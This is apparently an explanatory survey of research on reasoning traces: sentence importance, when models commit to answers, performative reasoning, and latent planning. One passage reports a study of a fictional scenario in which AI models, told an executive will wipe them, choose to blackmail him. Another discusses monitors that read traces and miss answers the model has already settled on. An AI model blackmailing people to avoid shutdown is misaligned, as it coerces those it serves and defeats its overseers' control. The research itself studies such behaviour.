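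Even this comparison can't show that the corrections caused the right answers, as the researchers acknowledge. A sentence can predict an answer while barely affecting it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) had a model decide whether to interview job candidates. Traces containing "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in a no 99% of the time, but the sentence itself had almost no effect because the earlier text had already settled the decision.

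### Regenerating a trace from one sentence

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measure a sentence's effect on the answer in four steps:

1. Cut the trace just before the sentence, and let the model continue to a final answer 100 times.
2. Cut the trace just after the sentence, and let the model continue another 100 times.
3. From the first set, keep only the continuations that begin with a sentence of different meaning. A small network turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and two sentences count as different if the similarity of their lists is below 0.8, the median in the data.
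4. Compare the final answers in the two sets.

The comparison uses Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. If p(a) is the share of continuations that reach answer a without the sentence, and q(a) is the share with it, the sentence's counterfactual importance is

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) ln( p(a) / q(a) )

Suppose that 90% of continuations with the sentence answer 19 and 10% answer 20, while continuations without it split evenly. The importance is

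0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.1) ≈ −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51

The unit is the nat, which goes with natural logarithms. If the sentence made no difference, the result would be 0.

A sentence can score as important without being helpful, since one that pushed 90% of continuations towards the wrong answer would also score 0.51. Swapping the two sets here would give 0.37, because the score depends on their order.

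### Plans and doubts matter more than sums

Bogdan and colleagues applied this to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. They chose ten difficult maths problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences each.

GPT-4o sorted the sentences into eight categories: problem setup, plan generation, fact retrieval, active computation, uncertainty management (which includes backtracking), result consolidation, self-checking and the final answer. Active computation and fact retrieval made up more than half of the sentences, but plan generation and uncertainty management had higher counterfactual importance than either.

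In one problem, the model has to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first counts four binary digits for each of the five digits, which gives 20, but the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. In the thirteenth sentence of its trace, the model decides to convert the number to decimal instead, and its chance of reaching the correct answer, 19, rises sharply. The arithmetic that follows is necessary, but the model nearly always does it once it has chosen this approach.

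Which steps look most important depends on the method. Forced answering cuts the trace off and makes the model answer at once. With this method, computation steps looked most important, because a plan can't do much for the answer if the model never carries it out.

The ranking also held in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but on the same ten problems. The model could easily have got these problems right or wrong, so the choice of approach could easily affect the answer. The planning is also about how to solve a problem. In the invented week of dinners, a sentence like "The list has to cover seven dinners" would count as problem setup, which had moderate to high importance in the maths traces.

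### Following the influence inside the model

Bogdan and colleagues also looked at attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it computes a new one. Each layer has many attention heads. Most attend widely over the earlier text, but some concentrate on a few sentences. The researchers call these receiver heads and found them by calculating kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values are far above the rest.

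Receiver heads attended most to planning, uncertainty and self-checking sentences. But self-checking sentences had low counterfactual importance, so a sentence that receives a lot of attention doesn't necessarily change the answer.

Switching off heads gave some causal evidence that receiver heads matter more for solving problems than other heads do. The full model solved 64% of a separate set of problems. With 512 of its 1,920 heads switched off, it solved 28% if they were the strongest receiver heads and 37% if they were other heads from the same layers. With 256 switched off, the gap was only 4 points and could easily be due to chance.

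In a third method, the researchers blocked attention to one sentence at a time, much as Lee and colleagues did, and measured the effect on each later sentence. The results correlated positively with those from resampling in 19 of the 20 traces, but the average correlation was only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected, because blocking attention measures a sentence's direct influence, while resampling also includes its indirect effects.

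### When the model has the same idea again

Removing a sentence may have little effect on the answer if the model writes something similar two sentences later. The removed sentence would then have low counterfactual importance, even though the idea it expresses may be essential.

Macar and colleagues therefore measured resilience, the number of times they had to resample before an idea stayed out of the trace. They also calculated a stricter version of counterfactual importance, using only continuations in which nothing similar to the removed sentence reappeared.

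The researchers tested both measures on a fictional scenario in which an AI system reads that an executive is about to wipe it and is having an affair. They used four models and took 20 traces that led to blackmail from each. Under the original measure, all kinds of sentence had similar importance. Under the stricter one, planning sentences stood out as important, while statements about self-preservation had almost no effect and were the easiest to remove.

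The planning result may partly follow from how the stricter measure is defined, though. A trace that never again mentions anything like a plan to threaten the executive is unlikely to end with a threat, whatever made the model drop the idea. The self-preservation finding is more informative, since a model could easily blackmail someone without writing that its survival comes first.

In the same study, inserting handwritten sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern into a trace hardly changed how often the models chose blackmail. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself had produced at that point in the trace had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail. Models often ignored or quickly overrode inserted text that didn't fit. Experiments that use handwritten edits may therefore underestimate how much a model depends on its trace.

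### Can a reader tell which steps matter?

Two steps can read almost identically but have very different effects. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a geometry problem. In one step, the model flags a possible error in the problem setup and proposes to check again. There is no error, and the step doesn't change the model's chance of reaching its final answer. A later step flags a possible error in the coordinates of point A. Those coordinates are wrong, and the chance rises from about 52% to 94%.

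Du and colleagues measure importance as a step's advantage:

advantage = P(final answer after the step) − P(final answer before the step)

For the second check, the advantage is 0.94 − 0.52 = 0.42. Unlike KL divergence, advantage shows whether a step moved the model towards or away from an answer, and it ignores shifts in probability between other answers.

Advantage also treats predictable steps differently from counterfactual importance. Take the earlier example, where 19 is the answer in 90% of continuations with the sentence and 50% without it. If the model would write much the same sentence 95 times out of 100 anyway, the chance of it answering 19 is already 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.88 before it writes the sentence. The advantage is only 0.02, but the counterfactual importance is still 0.51. Because advantage picks out unexpected steps, it can be zero for a routine calculation that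 the answer depends on, even when counterfactual importance is high.

Du and colleagues called a step consequential if they were at least 95% sure that it changed the probability by more than 10 points. In a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, about 2% of steps qualified with thinking off, and fewer with thinking on. In correct responses with thinking on, computation and uncertainty management steps were consequential most often. This agrees with *Thought Anchors* about uncertainty management but not about computation. The studies also divide traces differently. Du and colleagues split them at blank lines, so one step may contain both a plan and the calculation that carries it out.

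They then asked language models to find the consequential steps from the text alone. The score was the area under the precision–recall curve, which is high when a model ranks the few consequential steps above the rest. Random ranking scores about 0.02. Even a perfect ranking couldn't reach 1, because the researchers estimated each step's true effect from only 50 continuations. They estimated that the highest realistic score was roughly 0.5 to 0.6.

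The best untrained judge scored about a ninth of the ceiling. Trained judges did better, scoring 0.28–0.30 on responses with wrong answers but only 0.07–0.10 on correct ones. Part of this gap may arise because the consequential step in a wrong response is often the one that states the answer, which is easy to spot.

Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, reached a similar conclusion using a different definition of importance. They counted a step as important if the model could no longer reach the correct answer without it. They looked only at the part of the trace needed to reach that answer, and their best method could delete roughly 70–80% of the steps in that part.

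Gemini 2.5 Pro read the text and correctly classified steps as important or removable at most about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes of the activations of the model that wrote the trace were right at least 80% of the time, without using anything after the step. The labels came from a method that also uses that model's internals, which could favour the probes. Still, both studies found that a capable reader can't reliably pick out the steps that matter. Knowing that planning sentences matter more on average is therefore little help in judging a particular one.

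### Do changes of strategy improve the answer?

In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) examined whether "aha moments" like the one DeepSeek reported improve the answer. They used more than a million traces, most of them from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model at different stages of reinforcement learning. GPT-4o labelled only 6.3% of the traces as containing a shift, meaning that the model explicitly reconsidered and then changed its strategy.

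For the Qwen model, 2.6% of traces with a shift were correct, compared with 16.4% of those without one. The results for each task show that this comparison is misleading.

| Task | Traces with a shift | Accuracy without a shift | Accuracy with a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptic crosswords | 1.2% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
| Maths | 2.6% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Rush Hour (sliding-block puzzles) | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

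More than 80% of the shifts came from Rush Hour puzzles, which the model almost never solved. In maths, shifts were associated with lower accuracy, and the researchers found the same pattern in larger models. In crosswords, shifts were associated with higher accuracy.

Comparing traces for the same problem shrank the disadvantage in maths from 18 points to about 8. The advantage in crosswords fell to about 3 points, which could be chance. But even on the same problem, a model may be more likely to change strategy in a trace that has already gone wrong. Such a trace might do worse than average and still do better than it would have without the change.

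Nyandwi and colleagues' positive result for self-correction doesn't necessarily conflict with this. Fixing one step is a smaller change than abandoning a strategy, and their comparison used a more capable thinking model. They also found that, among traces where the judge had detected a mistake, accuracy was 39 points higher in those with self-correction. The high counterfactual importance of uncertainty sentences is compatible with both results, because that measure also counts changes for the worse.

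d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro then prompted the model to reconsider after it had finished. Its accuracy in maths rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second pass corrected 50,574 wrong answers and spoiled 23,500 right ones. In crosswords, accuracy rose by only 0.45 points. The prompt also made the model do more work, so the gain in maths may not come from reconsidering as such. Every task in the study had a checkable answer, and it is unclear whether a change of approach helps or hurts when a model is writing an essay.

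### Rewarding the answer doesn't make the trace matter

Reinforcement learning could make a model rely more on its trace, but it doesn't have to. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, applied RLVR to a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 40 types of puzzle and maths problem. They cut each trace after every token k and recorded p_k, the probability of the model's final answer at that point. They then compared it with p_T, the probability after the full trace:

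causal importance of reasoning = average over k of JS(p_k, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence. The score is about 0.18 nats if the answer's probability is 10% during the first half of the trace and 90% afterwards, and 0 if the probability is 90% throughout.

During training, this score fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and finished below 0.1 on 18. Accuracy could rise even when the score fell. In a task about transforming a grid of numbers, the traces shrank into vague plans that restated the operations without carrying them out. In geometry, the traces kept their intermediate results and the score rose.

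The researchers also trained the model to answer without a trace. On tasks where the trace had little causal importance and another model couldn't work out the answer from it, this version scored 5 points higher on average than the version trained with a trace. On the other tasks, the version trained with a trace scored 18 points higher. Low scores on these two measures therefore seem to identify tasks that the model could learn without a trace.

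Yu and colleagues found two remedies. On eight tasks with scores near zero, training first on 64 traces from a stronger model raised the final score from about 0.05 to 0.4. Adding the score to the reward also made the traces more important, without reducing accuracy.

These were small models, and harder problems may force a model to use its trace. But RLMT also rewards only the response, so it too could produce a model that writes a plausible plan and barely uses it.

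### The cost of resampling

Resampling every sentence of the 20 traces in *Thought Anchors* 100 times takes about 288,000 continuations. If the average continuation is half as long as a full trace, that is about 600 million tokens for ten maths problems. Du and colleagues used 50 continuations per step and still left out the 19% of thinking traces that had more than 600 steps.

Using fewer samples makes the estimates noisier. With 100 continuations, a share near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points. If the model nearly always writes the same sentence again, only ten continuations may contain a different sentence, and the standard error for those ten rises to 16 points. Researchers can avoid some of the sampling by skipping the end of the trace, since Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* that later steps often leave the probability of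 the answer unchanged.

For the job applications, Macar and colleagues used a design that needed less compute. They generated 500 traces for each version of an application and resampled only once from each sentence. They grouped similar sentences and averaged the effects within each group, so the results measure the effect of a kind of sentence rather than of a particular sentence in one trace. Sentences calling a candidate overqualified, for instance, pushed the model towards answering no.

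### When there is no single final answer

Open-ended responses cause a more basic problem. If a model continues the dinner trace 200 times, it may write 200 different menus. No menu from one set of continuations would then appear in the other, so the formula for KL divergence would divide by zero and make every sentence seem infinitely important.

Researchers therefore have to reduce the responses to a few outcomes. In the blackmail study, a language model sorted each response into one of six categories, from acceptance to explicit blackmail. The job decisions were yes or no.

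How important a sentence looks depends on which outcome is measured. Suppose hummus appears in 5% of menus when the trace contains the tahini sentence and in 40% when it doesn't, while 97% of menus stay under the $60 budget either way. The sentence then has an importance of 0.56 nats for whether the menu contains hummus and 0 for whether it meets the budget. Neither figure measures whether the sentence made the menu better.

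One could measure that by scoring every response with a reward model and comparing the average scores before and after the sentence. This would be Du and colleagues' advantage with a quality score in place of a right or wrong answer. It would inherit the reward model's biases, including any bias toward self-praise. A plan that changed the response without making it better or worse would also score zero, even if the model followed it exactly.

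## When has the model settled on its answer?

A model can reach its answer long before its trace ends, as DeepSeek-R1 did in the robe problem. If it would have answered 3 at any point after its first calculation, the rechecking that followed did not affect the answer, however careful it looks.

A commitment point is the place in a trace after which the model's final answer no longer changes. Performative reasoning is text after this point that still reads as deliberation. Finding a commitment point takes much less compute than measuring the counterfactual importance of every sentence, because researchers only need the model's current answer at each point in one trace. That answer is difficult to get before the model has stated it.

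### Three ways to track the answer

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared three methods on the same multiple-choice traces.

With forced answering, researchers cut the trace off after a chosen step, add the marker that ends it, and write the beginning of the answer themselves. The next token has to be the letter of an option, so they can measure the probability the model gives to each letter. They repeat this after every step to track the model's answer through the trace. The model can do very little further work between the cut and the letter, but the cut itself may disturb it. Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, found that Qwen3-8B's forced answers became much less accurate when the last tenth of its traces was included. Many of those traces contained a formatting command for boxed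 answers, which made the model more likely to pick "A". Without that explanation, the model's later reasoning would have seemed to lead it away from correct answers.

Attention probes do not alter the trace. An ordinary probe reads the activations at a single token, whereas an attention probe reads them at every token so far, learns which tokens to give more weight, and predicts from the weighted combination. Boppana and colleagues trained attention probes on the beginnings of traces, cut at random lengths, to predict which option the model would finally choose. Averaged over all positions in R1's traces, the best attention probe was right 88% of the time, compared with 32% for the best ordinary probe, which was barely better than guessing.

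A probe could in principle work out answers itself instead of reading them from the model. To rule this out, the researchers trained another attention probe on random labels, and it did no better than chance. This is a weak control, because a probe trained on random labels would fail on new questions even if it could work out answers itself.

The third method uses a monitor, a second language model that sees only the text. The monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read each partial trace and predicted which option the model would choose, or replied "N/A" if the text gave no clear sign. It was instructed not to solve the question or treat the mention of an option as a preference. The monitor therefore estimates what an attentive reader could learn from the trace. If the other two methods find the answer well before the monitor does, the model has probably settled on an answer without showing it.

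### Easy questions and hard questions

Boppana and colleagues studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B using two sets of questions. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics.

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering predicted the final answer with high accuracy from the start of the trace, while the monitor took much longer to do so. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started with much lower accuracy and improved gradually.

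To put a number on this, the researchers divided the traces into twentieths and calculated each method's average accuracy in each part. They fitted a smooth curve to the results and compared how steeply the curves rose:

performativity rate = average of | slope of probe accuracy − slope of monitor accuracy |

Suppose the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 85% to 95% over the whole trace, while the monitor's rises from 35% to 90%. The slopes are 0.10 and 0.55, so the rate is 0.45. If both rose from 30% to 80%, the rate would be 0. The same formula works with forced answering in place of the probe.

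| Model and questions | Probe and monitor | Forced answering and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

R1's reasoning therefore seems to be performative on the easier questions but hardly performative on the harder ones. The contrast is weaker for GPT-OSS, whose rate on the hard questions is still about half its rate on the easy ones.

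The rate would be 0 even if the monitor stayed 40 points behind the probe throughout, because their slopes would match. The instruction to prefer "N/A" to an early guess may also make the monitor slower than a typical reader. The GPQA-Diamond probes were trained only on MMLU-Redux traces. They were right just 68% of the time for R1 and 51% for GPT-OSS, and a poor probe could miss an answer the model had already reached. But forced answering doesn't depend on a probe, and it gives almost the same result for R1.

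Two of R1's MMLU-Redux traces show the difference. The first answers a question about what "New World Order" meant. The probe's confidence in option B was over 90% before the trace began, yet the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The second answers a question about the output of a line of Python 3 code. The probe's top prediction was an option that would be right in Python 2, until the model wrote about how the versions differ. The written answer and the probe's prediction then changed at about the same time.

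Ballon and colleagues provide further evidence that traces help models answer hard questions. They forced five open-weight models to answer after each tenth of a trace. On GPQA-Diamond, accuracy rose from 31–42% with no trace to 49–73% with the full trace. A trace of the same length from a different question didn't help and sometimes lowered accuracy. Shuffling the tokens of the question's own trace removed most of the gain, so the models were using the trace's content about the question.

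Model size seems to matter too. Boppana and colleagues repeated the MMLU-Redux analysis on four smaller models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. Average probe accuracy rose from 55% for the model with 1.5 billion parameters to 73% for the one with 32 billion, compared with 88% for R1 itself. The smallest model's answer was nearly unpredictable at first and became clear only in the second half of the trace. Smaller models also had a smaller gap between probe and monitor, especially early on, presumably because they could answer fewer questions without reasoning. However, R1 also differs from the smaller models in its training, since it went through reinforcement learning and they learned by imitation.

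### Does backtracking mark a change of mind?

If models wrote "Wait" purely out of habit, they would write it as often when they were sure of the answer as when they were unsure. To test this, Boppana and colleagues had Gemini mark backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations in the traces. They then selected the 215 of R1's 522 MMLU-Redux traces in which the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or higher throughout.

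These confident traces had 0.020 turning points per step, compared with 0.045 in the rest. For GPT-OSS, the figures were 0.053 and 0.096. Turning points were thus about twice as common when the model wasn't confident throughout, which is weaker than the claim in the paper's abstract that they occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's prediction. Most turning points were reconsiderations, and explicit backtracking was rare in both groups.

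Turning points therefore help identify the responses in which the model's preference changed, but they don't reliably show when it changed. The researchers looked for jumps of 20 percentage points in the probability of the leading answer between one step and the next, and checked for turning points within ten steps. In R1's MMLU-Redux traces, reconsiderations were twice as common after a jump as at other times, as if the text followed a change that had already happened. This pattern didn't hold on GPQA-Diamond. In GPT-OSS, turning points tended to come before the jumps. Changing the jump size or the number of steps altered the results considerably.

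### Where is the commitment point?

Other studies put the commitment point in different places, partly because they define it differently. Scalena and colleagues force the model to answer after every sentence and define the commitment boundary as the sentence where the probability of the model's preferred answer rises most from the sentence before.

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, also use forced answering, but they look for the last time the answer changes. Parekh and Goyal (2026), in *Drop the Act*, look for the first time the forced answer is correct, even if it later changes.

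Here is an invented trace of eight sentences. The correct answer is B.

| After sentence | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | C | B | C | B | B | B | B | B | B |
| Probability | 35% | 40% | 45% | 50% | 55% | 90% | 92% | 94% | 95% |

The first correct answer comes after sentence 1, the last change after sentence 3, and the largest rise after sentence 5. Depending on which of these counts as commitment, seven-eighths, five-eighths or three-eighths of the sentences come after it. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) uses a stricter test, in which the eventual answer must take the lead by a set margin before it can be read in the text, and keep the lead from then on.

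Scalena and colleagues found that the answer usually arrives abruptly. In traces from gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. It came 43–68% of the way through these traces, depending on the task, but only 13–23% of the way through those of Google's Gemma 4. They concluded that the model matters more than the difficulty of the task, whereas Boppana and colleagues emphasise difficulty. They may disagree because Scalena and colleagues left out every question that the model could answer correctly without a trace, and one would expect the most performative reasoning on those questions.

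They also tested the boundary by altering numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces for competition maths problems. The model kept its original answer 95% of the time when they changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary, but only 61% of the time when they changed 20% of the numbers before it. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference somewhat, because in the second test they also removed everything after the boundary, so the model had no later text that could make up for the errors.

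Datta and colleagues found that forced answers often flip for a sentence or two and then back, about three times per trace on multiple-choice and maths questions. They therefore also calculated a smoothed version, which accepts a new answer only after it has lasted several sentences. With this smoothing, on average across four kinds of task, Qwen3-4B changed its answer in only 32% of cases and wrote another 760 tokens after the last change.

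That average covers very different tasks. In the smoothed version, Qwen3-4B kept the same answer throughout in 99% of cases when choosing a software tool, 67% when answering multiple-choice questions and 24% when solving maths problems. On three harder benchmarks, 32–67% of the tokens still came after the last change of answer.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, used the logit lens to read the answer from inside nine open-weight models. The logit lens converts activations from partway through the network directly into token probabilities, which the network normally does only after its last layer. The researchers counted a model as committed when the correct answer had a probability above 0.3, and they counted the trace as having reached the answer once the correct answer had appeared anywhere in the text. The two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps.

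Among the mismatches, 58.0% were what the paper calls confabulated steps, in which the internal signal barely changed. Li, Yang and colleagues interpret these as text written after the model had committed to an answer. This interpretation may be wrong, because the correct answer can appear in a trace before the model favours it, perhaps because the model is listing the options, and the internal signal can be flat because the model hasn't committed to anything. The paper also reports that 85% of confabulated steps occurred without the internal signal settling at least two steps before the answer appeared in the text, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that most of them follow an early commitment.

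An intervention gives better evidence. When the researchers replaced the text of purely confabulated steps, accuracy changed by only 0.2 percentage points, while replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more. So the confabulated steps contributed little to the answer, regardless of why the signal was flat.

Li, Yang and colleagues also found that the two signals agreed least in the settings where writing a trace improved accuracy most. This seems to conflict with the results for R1, where the probe and the monitor improved together on the harder questions. But the correlation was moderate (−0.42) and depended heavily on one planning benchmark, ProsQA. A trace could also be essential up to the commitment point and performative after it, which would produce a large gain in accuracy and many mismatches.

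### An available answer may not be settled

Researchers can sometimes extract information that the model isn't yet using to choose its answer. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), probes could recover the carries in arithmetic problems during the trace, though less accurately than at the prompt or the answer. But the model's preferred answer kept changing, and it usually became stably correct only near the end. The paper recommends comparing probes with the model's preference and checking that the preference lasts. Boppana and colleagues partly do this, because forced answering measures the preference directly. On MMLU-Redux, forced answering and the probe both indicated that the answer was available early.

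A model may revise even a stable preference. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) divides traces at the sentences where the model proposes an answer. The model typically begins the next segment by saying that it will revise or verify its work. If the check finds nothing wrong, the commitment point falls before the check, and the check looks redundant.

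Researchers can identify a model's commitment point, where it settles on its answer, only after the trace is complete. Suppose a model proposes an answer and then makes five independent checks, each with a 10% chance of changing it. In 59% of traces (0.9⁵), no check changes the answer, so all five come after the commitment point. But a model that skipped its checks would miss the changes in the other 41%.

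Text written after the model has settled on its answer can also prepare the response, which a benchmark that requires only a letter can't detect. In the week of dinners, the model works out the $49 total after settling on the menu. If the menu counts as the answer, the sum comes after commitment, but the model still needs it for the response because it planned to put the total at the end. Scalena and colleagues likewise warn that text after the boundary may have uses that forced answering can't detect, such as supporting later turns in a conversation. When Bhaskar and colleagues cut short their chat model's traces, its responses got much worse, although some of that damage may have come from the interruption itself.

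### Stopping early

Early exit is a better test of whether the later part of a trace matters to the answer. A program ends the trace once the model seems to have settled on an answer, without access to what the model would have written next.

Boppana and colleagues stopped R1 as soon as their probe's confidence reached a set threshold, and took the probe's prediction as the answer. On MMLU-Redux, stopping at 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, stopping at 80% confidence saved 50% of the tokens and also kept 97% of the accuracy. The abstract gives different figures, with savings of up to 80% and 30% respectively at similar accuracy, but doesn't state the confidence levels used.

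Datta and colleagues trained a probe to predict whether the current forced answer would match the final one. Using it saved Qwen3-4B about 500 tokens per question and lowered accuracy by less than 2%. On maths problems, saving 1,000 tokens lowered accuracy by about 4%.

Stopping early was riskier on some other tasks. Scalena and colleagues trained a probe on maths traces and applied it to logic puzzles that require long chains of deduction. Accuracy fell from 97% to 86%, and stopping early saved only 6% of the tokens. The probe sometimes detected a commitment before the boundary, so accuracy may have fallen as much because the probe was wrong as because the later text was useful. On the maths problems, waiting for five consecutive signs of commitment kept 98% of the accuracy and saved 26% of the tokens, while stopping at the first sign kept 89% and saved 39%.

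Stopping early can occasionally help. In experiments by Ballon and colleagues, models answered 7–11% of GPQA-Diamond questions correctly with no trace but incorrectly after the full trace. The reverse happened on many more questions, so on average the models still gained from finishing the trace.

Among these studies, the task closest to open-ended writing is composing a search query. Datta and colleagues counted two queries as the same if a small network scored their similarity in meaning at 0.9 or higher, where 1 is identical. By that standard, Qwen3-4B never changed its query in 54% of cases, or 63% after smoothing. But a search query is only a few words long. In a longer response, such as a plan for a week of dinners, the model could have settled on Monday's meal but not Thursday's, and a single similarity score would not show the difference.

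### Training performative steps away

Early exit leaves the model's habits unchanged. Parekh and Goyal instead changed what reinforcement learning rewards, so that the model would write less after reaching the answer. Their method has four steps:

1. Force an answer after every step in traces from the starting model. Label all the steps after the first correct answer as performative.
2. Train an attention probe to recognise these steps from the starting model's activations, then freeze the probe.
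3. During reinforcement learning, run each new trace through a frozen copy of the starting model and average the probe's scores.
4. If the average is above a threshold, give the trace no reward, even if the answer is right, and leave it out of the update.

The probe reads the activations of the frozen copy. If it read those of the model being trained, that model might learn to lower the score by changing its activations while writing the same text. With a frozen copy, only a change in the text can lower the score.

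The table compares this method with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same data. For tool use, the figures are the average share of each trace that the probe flagged. For the other tasks, they are the share of whole traces it flagged.

| Task | Ordinary training | With the filter | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming problems | 26.7% | 7.6% | −72% |
| Tool use | 52.7% | 46.8% | −11% |
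| MMLU-Redux | 1.6% | 0.8% | −50% |
| School maths | 0.6% | 0.0% | −100% |

Only the programming result is clearly more than chance. In school maths, the 100% reduction was from three flagged traces out of 500 to none. The low figures for MMLU-Redux are striking because Boppana and colleagues found a great deal of performative reasoning on those questions. But Parekh and Goyal used a 7-billion-parameter model and flagged a trace only if its overall score reached 0.9, so the two studies measure quite different things.

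On the programming problems, penalising length alone made the traces shorter but raised the flagged share to 37.4%. The model seems to have cut useful reasoning and kept the padding. GPT-4.1, which didn't see the probe's scores, rated 73% of the filtered model's programming traces as faithful, compared with 49% of those from the ordinarily trained model. A second judge, which compared unlabelled traces side by side, found the ordinarily trained model's trace more padded in 71% of school maths pairs but only 57% of programming pairs.

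The filter may also have made the model worse at programming. In the paper's main table, accuracy rises from 30% to 37%, but these are the best scores from checks during training. At the end of training, the filtered model solved 24 of 131 test problems and the ordinary one solved 28. The difference could be due to chance, but the filter could plausibly have caused it. Under ordinary training, traces in the top third of probe scores were right about 33% of the time, compared with 9% in the bottom third, so a filter that discards high-scoring traces will discard many of the successes the model could have learned from.

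Parekh and Goyal ran each kind of training only once per task, so they can't tell how much the results vary between runs. Their main measure also relies on the probe that shaped the training. They acknowledge that forced answering shows when a correct answer becomes available, but not whether the written steps produced it.

They leave open-ended tasks to future work. The method can't yet handle them because its labels depend on knowing the correct answer. It could also penalise useful preparation. In 72% of the high-scoring programming traces, the model restarted a finished solution under a heading such as "Approach" or "Explanation". That is padding if the user only wants working code, but in a chat the model might be drafting the explanation the user asked for.

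## Do models plan without writing the plan down?

Training a model to predict the next token can also teach it to prepare for later ones. Suppose the text so far is "Someone who handles financial records is". The next token is probably "a" or "an", and the right choice depends on the noun that follows. A model that already represents "accountant" will predict the article better than one that doesn't. Attention also lets later predictions use activations from earlier tokens, so training to improve a late prediction can change what the model computes at much earlier tokens.

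Pretraining puts only limited pressure on a model to plan, because the model always sees the correct text up to the token it is predicting. If it wrongly predicts "a", the training text still supplies "an", and "accountant" becomes easy to predict without planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) suggests that reinforcement learning may put more pressure on models to plan, because a model must then continue from its own mistakes. The paper does not test this idea.

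### What a probe can read from the prompt

Much of the early evidence came from probes. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, studied four chat models and their four base models, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They recorded each model's activations at the end of the prompt, before it had written anything, and trained probes to predict six features of the response:

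- its length in tokens
- the number of steps in a maths solution
- which animal the model would introduce into a story
- which option it would choose after explaining its reasoning
- whether its answer to a hard multiple-choice question would be right
- whether it would correctly accept or doubt a factual statement

The probes' predictions of length and number of steps correlated strongly with the real values in chat models and more weakly in base models. The probes also beat random guessing on the other four features. When Hanna and Ameisen repeated the story test on one of the same models, Llama-3 8B, the probe's F1 score was between 0.6 and 0.7. Guessing among the four possible animals would score about 0.25.

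Dong and colleagues tried to rule out simple explanations. They made the classes equal in size, so a probe couldn't do well by always naming the most common animal. They excluded responses that revealed the animal or the chosen option at the start. They also trained probes on one collection of prompts and tested them on another. Scores fell but stayed above the baseline.

The models were much worse than the probes at predicting their own responses. When the researchers prompted them to estimate an answer's length before writing it, the base models' estimates had almost no correlation with the real length, and the chat models' were only slightly better. A model's activations can therefore contain information that the model doesn't output when prompted for it.

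However, a probe may be picking up on features of the request instead of a plan. "Why are oceans important to the global ecosystem?" calls for a longer answer than a question about a capital city, and a person could guess that without seeing inside the model. A probe could therefore beat random guessing without detecting a plan. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output far ahead, although the task needs no planning. Dong and colleagues also left open whether the information they found influences the response.

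Hanna and Ameisen tested this for the story animals with activation patching. They paired prompts that led to different animals, such as a fox and an owl, and replaced all the activations at the last token of the first prompt with those from the last token of the second. If the model had stored its choice of animal there, the first story should now contain an owl. In every model they tested, the second prompt's animal appeared less than 10% of the time, and usually the animal didn't change.

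The model could still have stored its choice across several earlier tokens, which this patch did not change. But the stories also contained little that pointed to a particular animal before naming it. In one, "a small, curious fox" runs into a garage, and everything before the word "fox" would also fit a kitten.

### A causal definition of latent planning

Hanna and Ameisen therefore propose a stricter definition of latent planning. The model must have an internal representation of a later word or idea that meets two conditions:

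1. Forward planning: the representation causes the model to write that word or idea, more than one token later.
2. Backward planning: the representation also causes the model to write earlier text that prepares for it.

The sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin" shows why the second condition matters. A model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But the model would write "is" whatever the capital was. Only the first condition holds, so this counts as early recall, not planning.

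"Someone who handles financial records is an accountant" can meet both conditions, because the noun determines the article. The researchers used transcoders to find the representation. These are extra networks that break a layer's computation into features, each of which ideally responds to a single concept. In Qwen3-14B, features for "accountant" were active at the word "is". These features strengthened others that make "an" more likely, and the model wrote "an".

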